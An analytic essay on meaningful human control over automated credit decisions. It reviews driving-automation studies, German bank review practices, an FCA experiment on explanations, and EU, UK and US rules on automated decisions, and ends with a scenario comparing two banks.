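ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

A manager who signs off on every recommendation without assessing the candidates has the authority to hire but not the ability to use it well. Similarly, the bank's head of credit may have formal authority over the model while only the supplier can change it. Her authority then exceeds her ability, and she can't make the decisions reflect her reasons. The third property, whose stated purpose is to let people act on their responsibility, therefore serves tracking as well as tracing.

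The links mainly support tracing. People who make morally significant decisions should be aware of their responsibility at the time, and others should be able to work back from an outcome to the decisions behind it. A record of those decisions would also help test tracking. If the penalty for a new job reappears in April, a log could show whether somebody restored it on purpose or a scheduled retraining brought it back.

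Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues regard all four properties as necessary from a design perspective but not sufficient. Each property is a matter of degree, and the researchers set no thresholds. A bank could have a written boundary, trained staff, a clear chain of authority and a complete log, and still refuse people because they have new jobs. The properties make tracking more likely, but an auditor who confirmed all four would still have to run the altered cases.

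### Measurements in cars

Most attempts at measurement come from research on driving. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, reused interviews with 103 people who were trying out Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" Beta software, which steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. They kept 99 of the interviews. A program searched the transcripts for words about driving tasks, such as "brake", with words about safety or trust close behind them. The researchers then judged whether the car had done what the driver had reason to want in each passage, and whether the driver felt safe or trusted the car. Adding up their counts for accelerating, braking, lane changing and lane keeping gives these totals:

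| Driver's attitude | Car tracked the driver's reason | Car did not track it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Felt safe | 41 | 13 |
| Felt unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusted the car | 22 | 2 |
| Lacked trust | 1 | 9 |

Drivers never felt unsafe when the car tracked their reasons, but they felt safe in 13 of the 50 passages about safety in which it did not. Some felt safe because they could take over. One driver kept a foot near the accelerator in case the car braked suddenly. Another often had to brake manually at stop signs because the car slowed down too late, but never felt unsafe.

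The classification is open to question. One driver was impressed that the car kept choosing lanes that didn't look faster but turned out to be faster ten seconds later. Suryana and colleagues count this as a failure to track his reasons because he didn't expect the car's choices, but he presumably wanted the faster lane, and the car chose it. They seem to have measured whether the car met drivers' expectations, which differs from tracking their reasons when the car has information the driver lacks. The strong association in the table also comes partly from the method, because the same complaint about bad braking can count as evidence both that the car didn't track the driver's reason and that he felt unsafe. The interviews contain no altered cases, so they can't show what the car would have done if a driver had wanted something else.

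Calvert (2025) describes a score for meaningful human control in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*. He and his colleagues calculated it for automated driving by estimating how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. The score evaluates the tracing condition, so a car could score well without tracking anyone's reasons.

The driving-simulator study *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* compares drivers' feelings with their behaviour. The researchers recruited 24 people aged 23 to 36 from the university community in Delft. Each wore a virtual reality headset and drove repeatedly along a rural road, overtaking slower traffic. The car controlled its own speed and followed a pre-recorded path, and the participants could only steer. In every automated run, the path led towards a motorcyclist without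 warning, so the driver had to intervene to avoid a crash.

Each participant drove once without automation, four times with shared control and four times with traded control. In shared control, the driver and the automation turned the wheel at the same time. In traded control, the automation stopped steering when the driver applied enough force and resumed gradually after the driver had eased off for more than a second. After each automated run, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including that they had sufficient control and that the car understood their intentions. Five came from the second, third and fourth design properties, and the other two were about safety and trust.

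With shared control, drivers reacted faster, used less peak force, intervened more often and kept more time between themselves and a collision. They also seemed to feel more in control, though the researchers hadn't predicted this and treat it as exploratory. The links between behaviour and feelings were weaker. The researchers had predicted 15 and confirmed one, which was that the more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them (a standardised slope of −0.34, p = 0.001). Chance alone would produce about one positive result on average in 15 tests at the usual 5% level, but this one remains significant after correcting for the number of tests.

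Contrary to expectation, drivers also felt more in control in runs where they reacted later to the failure (a slope of 0.24, p = 0.014). This could be a fluke, since it would not be significant after the same correction. If the link is real, feeling in control is a poor guide to how well someone is controlling a car.

The most useful finding for tracking is that drivers felt understood by the car when its path happened to suit them. The car could not have understood them, because it followed a fixed path with fixed settings and never adapted to anyone. The researchers accept that feeling in control doesn't prove that the conditions for control hold, and they present the study mainly as a demonstration of a method. The sample was also small and young.

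### What carries over to decisions about people

A driver can feel through the steering wheel within a second that the car is pulling the wrong way. The head of credit gets no such immediate feedback when the bank refuses the supervisor a loan. The refusal letter goes to him, and she sees only quarterly figures, which don't reveal a wrongful refusal because a loan that was never made can't default. Even drivers' feelings were unreliable evidence of tracking, and hers are based on much less information. If she reports that the model reflects her thinking, the bank should treat her report as a reason to test the model.

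The method carries over to the bank better than the questionnaires do. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* advises researchers to begin with a scenario in which the operator's reasons and the automation may conflict. For the bank, that means applications where the scorecard's result is likely to differ from the head of credit's judgment, such as those from people with new jobs but otherwise good files. Routine applications would mostly show that both favor high incomes and low debts.

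The participants also described their experience in terms of particular moments, which averages over a whole run didn't capture well. Averages can mislead a bank too. Suppose the head of credit decides 200 applications without seeing the scores and agrees with the bank on 190 of them, or 95%. If all ten disagreements are among the sample's 12 applicants who have just changed jobs, the bank is ignoring her reasons in most of the cases where they matter.

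Banks can count overrides cheaply, but the count may be a poor measure of officers' control. An override is the closest equivalent to a driver pulling at the wheel, and in the simulator study the number of interventions didn't predict any of the ratings, although drivers both intervened more often and felt more in control with shared control. A count of overrides also doesn't show whether officers would disagree with the scorecard when they had reason to. The bank can test that by giving them some applications whose recommendations it knows to be wrong, as long as somebody corrects the decisions before the letters go out.

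Only the applicant notices a wrong refusal at once. Complaints are therefore a useful signal, but the bank hears only from people who know what went wrong and think it worth complaining about. Someone refused because of a new job may never learn the reason.

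## Human review in credit lending, in practice and in law

Banks publish little about how they decide on loans, so Züger and colleagues reconstructed the German process by consulting people who each knew part of it. They started with desk research and a rough diagram of who does what. Next they held a round table with 13 experts, including bankers, researchers and consumer advocates, and then 13 interviews with 19 people. Ten of the 19 worked for lenders, in jobs ranging from management to IT. The other nine included debt counsellors, staff of Germany's main credit bureau (Schufa) and officials of the financial regulator (BaFin). After each stage, the researchers corrected the diagram and listed what seemed to influence the people in it.

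The study covers consumer loans of up to about €1 million. It can show where a person's reasons could enter a decision, but not how often they change the decision, because the researchers relied on the experts' accounts and didn't compare the system's recommendations with the final decisions.

### Where people enter the decision

According to the interviewees, the banks' own systems use fixed rules and no machine learning. Management decides on the rules and IT staff put them into the system. The system combines the bank's own data, such as income and account history, with a score from a credit bureau, and shows the front-desk adviser a traffic light. Green means the adviser should generally approve the loan, and red means she should reject it. Yellow means the rules produce no clear result. The application then goes to a risk analyst, who reviews it individually and can decide largely independently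 of the system.

Advisers also help applicants fill in the form, which matters because the fields don't fit everybody. One banker complained that online applications have no free-text field where customers can describe a situation the other fields don't cover. Staff can sometimes process such cases by hand. One interviewee recalled a couple on parental leave who applied for a home loan. He would never have expected the bank to grant it, but a colleague found their situation understandable and told him to do everything manually.

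Another adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment shortly before retiring. His pension would start in ten months, and the payment would easily cover the gap. The system treated him simply as someone without an income. If the bank's management wants to lend to people who can repay, it has a reason to lend to this man, but the rules don't account for that reason. An adviser who intervenes makes the bank as a whole track it better.

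Züger and colleagues recommend the yellow light as a model for other fields, since it refers uncertain cases to a person. But it only catches cases that are unclear by the system's own rules. The man with the severance payment could easily get a clear red, and so could someone the system penalises under a rule management no longer believes in. These cases reach a person only if someone notices that a clear answer is wrong.

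An adviser may not be able to do anything about it. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) summarises the institute's report for practitioners. The German original appeared in April, before the academic paper, and the English version in December, six months after it. It describes a narrower role for front-desk staff than the paper's examples suggest. They can see the scores, but when the light is clearly green or red they have no authority to decide, except in unusual cases that need a special solution. An adviser who thinks a red light is wrong may therefore have to persuade a colleague with authority before her reason can affect the decision.

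The credit bureau's influence is harder to trace. Its score enters the bank's calculation as a single number, based partly on data from third parties such as mobile phone companies. HIIG found that no person or institution has a complete overview of the process, and it criticises both banks and bureaus for a lack of transparency. A head of credit can decide how much the score counts, but not what goes into it. If the bureau lowered people's scores for something she considers irrelevant, she probably wouldn't know, and her analysts wouldn't see it in the file.

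### What gives a reviewer influence

Züger and colleagues distinguish the data that directly determine the outcome of an application from factors that influence the people handling it. They list seven factors about the people and seven about the technology, as well as outside circumstances such as interest rates, the law and a shortage of skilled staff.

Many of the 14 affect whether a reviewer with a good reason to disagree would act on it. An analyst may make a fresh assessment or start from the recommendation. If her promotion depends on accurate forecasts, she may be more cautious than if it depends on how much she lends. If a single wrong decision could have serious consequences for her, she may be less willing to depart from the system's advice. Such an analyst could be like the agoraphobic in Kozlovski's example.

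Understanding the system also matters. Some employees who worked closely with the recommendations called the system AI, while managers explained that it only followed rules. Züger and colleagues found that even experts sometimes greatly overestimated what these systems could do, which could make people trust them too much. Most interviewees considered human expertise in their profession superior, but others thought the system's recommendations were more objective.

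On the technical side, the list includes the quality of the data, the design of the screens, and whether anyone records and analyses the system's errors. Recording and analysing errors is particularly important for tracking. An analyst who corrects a wrong refusal helps one applicant, but if the bank also finds out why she had to correct it, management can change the rule for everybody.

People can have plenty of influence over a decision without improving tracking. One adviser described a customer who seemed fine until a colleague in the credit department remembered an earlier default in the same sector and said the bank didn't lend to that sector. This is a real counterpart to the invented head of credit who wants to refuse all florists. A financial researcher reported that some banks will refuse even a consumer loan that looks good on paper if an employee has a bad gut feeling. The bank's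 overseer probably would not want an isolated default or a vague feeling to settle these decisions.

The interviewees insisted that people make the decisions. This is believable for yellow lights, but the study gives no independent evidence for the rest. Züger and colleagues call for benchmarks that compare full automation with partial human oversight. Such a comparison would be more informative about tracking if researchers also recorded the reasons for each override.

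### Explanations and the ability to object

An applicant can bring a reason to the bank's attention only if she notices that something has gone wrong. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (*Credit where credit is due*, 2025) tested how different explanations affect whether applicants notice. Most of the researchers worked for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates lenders in the UK, and two were at the University of Warwick.

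*Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 8,860 British adults from an online panel to four groups. They chose this sample size to detect a difference of five percentage points between groups. Each participant saw the same five invented credit card applications, imagined being the applicant, and either accepted or challenged each result. The researchers warned participants that the algorithm could make mistakes and paid them for correct answers.

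To create the applications, the researchers built a simple decision tree from real credit files. It predicted whether someone would miss a payment within 12 months. One of the five applicants was rightly accepted and one rightly refused, judged by the researchers' own predictions. The other three refusals were mistakes:

- The algorithm used wrong data, counting a debt collection account that the applicant didn't have.
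- It relied on a single fact, a debt collection account, and ignored an income of £180,000 and low use of existing credit.
- It failed to consider relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

The first group saw all the data available to the algorithm, with their sources and the average for past applicants, but not which data it had used. The second group saw only the factors the algorithm had used, how important each was, and whether it had helped or hurt the application. The third group saw those factors with their sources and averages. The fourth group saw everything the third did, plus the exact rule, such as accepting people who had no debt collection accounts and no late payments in the last two years.

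The table gives the first group's results as percentages and the others as differences from them in percentage points.

| Measure | All available data | Factors used | Factors, sources and averages | The same plus the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgements overall | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
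| Refusal based on one fact | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Refusal that ignored relevant facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt confident about challenging a decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

Telling people how the algorithm worked made them slightly better at spotting wrong data in two of the three groups, but much worse at spotting bad reasoning. They also became more confident. Belton and colleagues hypothesize that people who see the algorithm's logic check whether it was followed and stop asking whether it makes sense, but they didn't design the experiment to test this.

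Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation. When the algorithm ignored an applicant's income, only the first group's explanation showed the income beside the average. The other groups could find it only in the applicant's profile. This can't explain the whole effect, because the fourth group did worse than the third on both reasoning errors, and the only difference between them was the rule.

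Wrong data and bad reasoning correspond roughly to the two parts of tracking. If a lender has the wrong facts about an applicant, an explanation can help the applicant correct them. If the lender has the right facts but gives them a weight that its head of credit no longer accepts, an explanation may encourage the applicant to accept the result. For example, a warehouse supervisor who reads that his new job counted against him can confirm that he started three months ago and conclude that the refusal was correct.

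The experiment ended when people accepted or challenged the decision. It doesn't show whether a lender would have listened to a challenge, so it covers only the first step by which an applicant's reason could affect the decision. It also tested members of the public, whereas the philosophical dispute over explanation is mostly about the people in charge. Loan officers know more about credit, but they handle hundreds of routine cases in which the algorithm is right. An experiment that gave officers these explanations would be useful for lenders that rely on human review.

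### European law on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based "solely" on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A lender may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if a law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the applicant can ask for a human to intervene, express her point of view and contest the decision.

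Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so lenders can easily avoid it by adding a person who approves whatever the computer recommends. Züger and colleagues say that Article 22 has led to humans being included as a formality.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from Schufa, a credit bureau. Schufa could say that it only calculated a probability and left the decision to the lender, but the Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Züger and colleagues read the ruling more broadly, as covering any process in which a person merely accepts a system's recommendation. That seems a natural extension, although the case concerned a score that one company passes to another.

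The Court's "draws strongly" test is in effect a test of whether the human makes a difference. A clerk draws strongly on a score if it would have led her to refuse the applicant whatever else she knew about him. The test therefore covers some of the same cases as the tracking condition. But it determines which decisions fall under Article 22, without requiring that they follow anyone's reasons. A head of credit might have excellent reasons to rely on a bureau's score, and her bank's decisions could track those reasons perfectly while drawing strongly on the score.

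In February 2025, the Court ruled on the right to an explanation in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied", clear enough for her to understand which of her data had been used and how. Giving her a formula isn't enough, but it may be acceptable to tell her how different data would have changed the result.

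This is a subjunctive conditional, like those that define tracking, but it varies the applicant's data and not the overseer's reasons. The bank could truthfully tell the supervisor that he would have received the loan if he had been in his job for two years. If the head of credit no longer cares about job tenure, this statement precisely describes the failure to track, but the bank still does what the ruling requires when it makes the statement.

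Article 22 of the GDPR still applies. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links it to an €825 million fine against Uber. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, but these were still under negotiation when the EU amended its AI Act in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. HIIG expects a revised consumer credit directive to require lenders from 2026 to tell consumers in plain language which factors mattered.

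### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers the design of systems as well as individual decisions. Software that assesses whether individuals are creditworthy counts as high-risk under the Act, unless its purpose is to detect fraud. Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, guard against relying on it too much, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

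These requirements resemble several of the factors that Züger and colleagues found in German banks. They demand much more than a person's presence, but they cover only what that person is able to do. The power to reverse an output helps only if the person would use it when there was reason to. Article 14 also doesn't require a person to confirm each loan decision. The Act has a rule of that kind for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it.

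These requirements don't apply to lenders yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, an amending regulation, came into force on 27 July and postponed them. The National Law Review reports that they will now apply to credit assessment systems from 2 December 2027, and AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives the same date for this group of systems.

Older systems may have longer to comply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendment also clarifies their grace period. Under this provision, the duties generally apply to a system that was in use before the deadline only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This could give a bank a reason to leave an old model alone even when its head of credit wants to change it. Removing the penalty for a new job might not count as a significant design change, but a cautious legal department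 could still advise against it.

Article 14 might not apply to the German banks' systems if they are as simple as the interviewees said, because the Act's introductory text says that the definition of AI should not cover systems that only apply rules defined by people. Article 14 could still apply to a bureau whose score the banks use.

### The British test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed its rules on automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't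 apply to earlier decisions.

A British lender may fully automate its refusals, though tighter limits apply if it uses especially sensitive data such as health records. It must give applicants information about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* doesn't define meaningful involvement, beyond requiring people to consider how far a decision rests on profiling. A minister can specify by regulation what counts. Another part of the Act, which covers the intelligence services, treats a decision as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. Giving a clerk an override button that is never used would take a decision outside that definition, but not outside the one that applies to banks.

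The data protection regulator, the ICO, gives a draft interpretation of meaningful human involvement in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer must assess the decision before it takes effect, consider the relevant facts, and have the authority to change the outcome. She also needs training in the system's logic and limits. The lender must meet these criteria in every case, so checking a sample of refusals isn't enough.

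Typing in an applicant's data doesn't count as involvement. If the ICO's criteria applied in Germany, red lights that an adviser can't overrule would probably be solely automated decisions, even if she had helped with the form. The analysts' decisions on yellow lights would probably not count as solely automated.

Designing the system doesn't count under the ICO's draft either, because it happens long before anyone applies and can't influence a specific outcome. This is the greatest difference from the theory of meaningful human control, under which people can control decisions through policies they set in advance. Züger and colleagues also take the broader view, defining the human in the loop to include anyone who significantly affects the quality of decisions at any stage, from development to later revision. Their definition includes the head of credit because of her work on the scorecard,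 which is irrelevant under the ICO's draft.

The ICO recognises control at a distance in one kind of case. If a shop decides which payment cards to accept and a computer rejects the others, the ICO attributes the decision to the people who made the rule. But when a system evaluates personal information, as credit scoring does, the ICO treats the system as making its own decision, even though a person chose the cut-off.

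The guidance remained a draft for longer than planned. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the consultation closed on 29 May 2026, the final version was due that summer, and a code that courts must take into account should follow in 2027. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. An ICO impact assessment (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, which is unsurprising since the law does not define the term.

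### Reasons for refusal in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a creditor that refuses an applicant credit to give specific reasons, whether or not a human was involved in the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires these to be the principal reasons. A creditor can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that a creditor may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons for adverse credit decisions, and that failing to understand its own methods is no defence. The circular adds that methods for explaining a model afterwards only approximate it, so creditors must be able to check the accuracy of these explanations.

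The bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025 through CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* also lists a later circular about the sample forms that lenders use for refusal notices. Lenders can no longer cite the first circular as the bureau's current view, but withdrawing it didn't repeal the statute or the regulation it interpreted, so they still have to give specific reasons. A lender that said its model was too complicated to explain would still have to reconcile this with the wording of Regulation B.

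Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the duty to disclose has little to do with an overseer's reasons. A lender must disclose a factor that its scoring system used, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted. If the scorecard still penalises new jobs after everyone at the bank, including the head of credit, has stopped believing that they signal risk, "length of employment" is an accurate reason for refusal, and omitting it because of that change of view would break the rule.

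Even so, lenders could use these notices to test tracking. If the head of credit received a monthly count of the reasons listed on them, she would soon notice that "length of employment" was still being used. The rule already requires lenders to produce this evidence for applicants, so they could show it to her as well with little extra effort.

The Act also forbids discrimination on grounds such as race, sex, religion and marital status. This part comes closest to requiring that decisions respond to reasons in a particular way, since a lender should not refuse a woman it would have accepted if she were a man. But the legislator chose these reasons, and the lender has to respect them whatever its head of credit thinks. HIIG considers German equal treatment law inadequate in this area and wants its protection extended to consumer credit, with the burden of proof on the lender.

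The rules compare as follows:

| Rule | A human's presence | Power to intervene | Explanation | Decision follows the overseer's reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22, with the Schufa ruling | Required unless an exception applies; a rubber stamp doesn't count | Yes, on request under the contract and consent exceptions | Covered by the Dun & Bradstreet ruling | Not required |
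| Dun & Bradstreet ruling | Not required | Not required | Yes, of the procedure actually applied | Not required |
| AI Act, Article 14 (for credit from December 2027) | Someone must oversee the system, but not every decision | Yes | The overseer must be able to interpret the output | Not required |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Optional for most loans | Yes, on request if the decision is solely automated | Information about the decision | Not required |
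| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Not required | Not required | Yes, the specific principal reasons | Only the legislator's reasons against discrimination |

This isn't necessarily a defect in the law. Most of these rules protect applicants, and an applicant has no obvious claim to have a bank follow its head of credit. If the head of credit were prejudiced, the applicant would be better off with a bank that didn't follow her.

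### One applicant at two banks

Suppose the head of credit gives up the job-tenure assumption in January. She tells the risk committee, but nobody changes the scorecard or the lending manual. In March the warehouse supervisor applies, with a new job and two missed payments that were his own fault. The scorecard still puts his risk at 12%, above the cut-off.

At this bank, an officer reviews every refusal before the letter goes out. She has been trained on the scorecard, reads the whole file and has authority to approve people against its recommendation. Last week she did so for a man living on a severance payment. This time she considers the applicant's missed payments and new job. She consults the manual, which still describes short job tenure as a warning sign, and refuses the loan. The letter gives the applicant both reasons and adds that the bank would have approved him if he had been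 in his job longer.

She seems to meet every criterion in the ICO's draft, so the decision isn't solely automated. Her review should also satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR, because she doesn't simply accept the score. She has the understanding and authority that Article 14 of the AI Act is meant to secure. The letter explains which data counted and how, and an American lender could give the same two reasons. Yet the head of credit would have approved the supervisor, because his estimate would be 5.8% without the penalty for a new job.

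The officer refused him because she thought the manual expressed the bank's policy, and she would have approved him if she had known what the head of credit now thinks. This weakens the reply that the decision follows her reasons. Her review was thorough and she exercised real judgement, but she applied an assumption that the overseer had abandoned two months earlier. A second officer with the same manual would probably have refused him too.

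Suppose another bank has the same scorecard but no officers. When its head of credit gives up the assumption, her staff set the scorecard to treat every applicant as having long job tenure. They test it on altered applications to confirm that a new job no longer affects the result, and the change takes effect the next day. The supervisor applies online and receives his loan within a minute, without anyone having looked at his application.

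On this point the second bank tracks its overseer's reasons and can show that it does. Legally, though, it is the bank without human involvement. UK law may allow this if the bank offers the required safeguards, while in the EU the bank would need one of the exceptions in Article 22. The head of credit's decision about job tenure determined the outcome, but the ICO would class that decision as part of the design.

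The second bank still needs the safeguards, and not only for legal reasons. If the supervisor's missed payments had been his former bank's mistake, he could raise this only by making representations to someone able to act on them. When policy changes, though, individual review depends on every officer hearing about the change and applying it in the same way.

Applicants' objections can also reveal that a policy is out of date. Suppose the supervisor contests his refusal at the first bank and argues that a new job doesn't indicate whether he will repay. An officer who grants him the loan has respected his right to contest the decision. But the bank will refuse the next applicant with a new job too, unless the officer also passes the argument to the head of credit, who would recognise it as her own reasoning.
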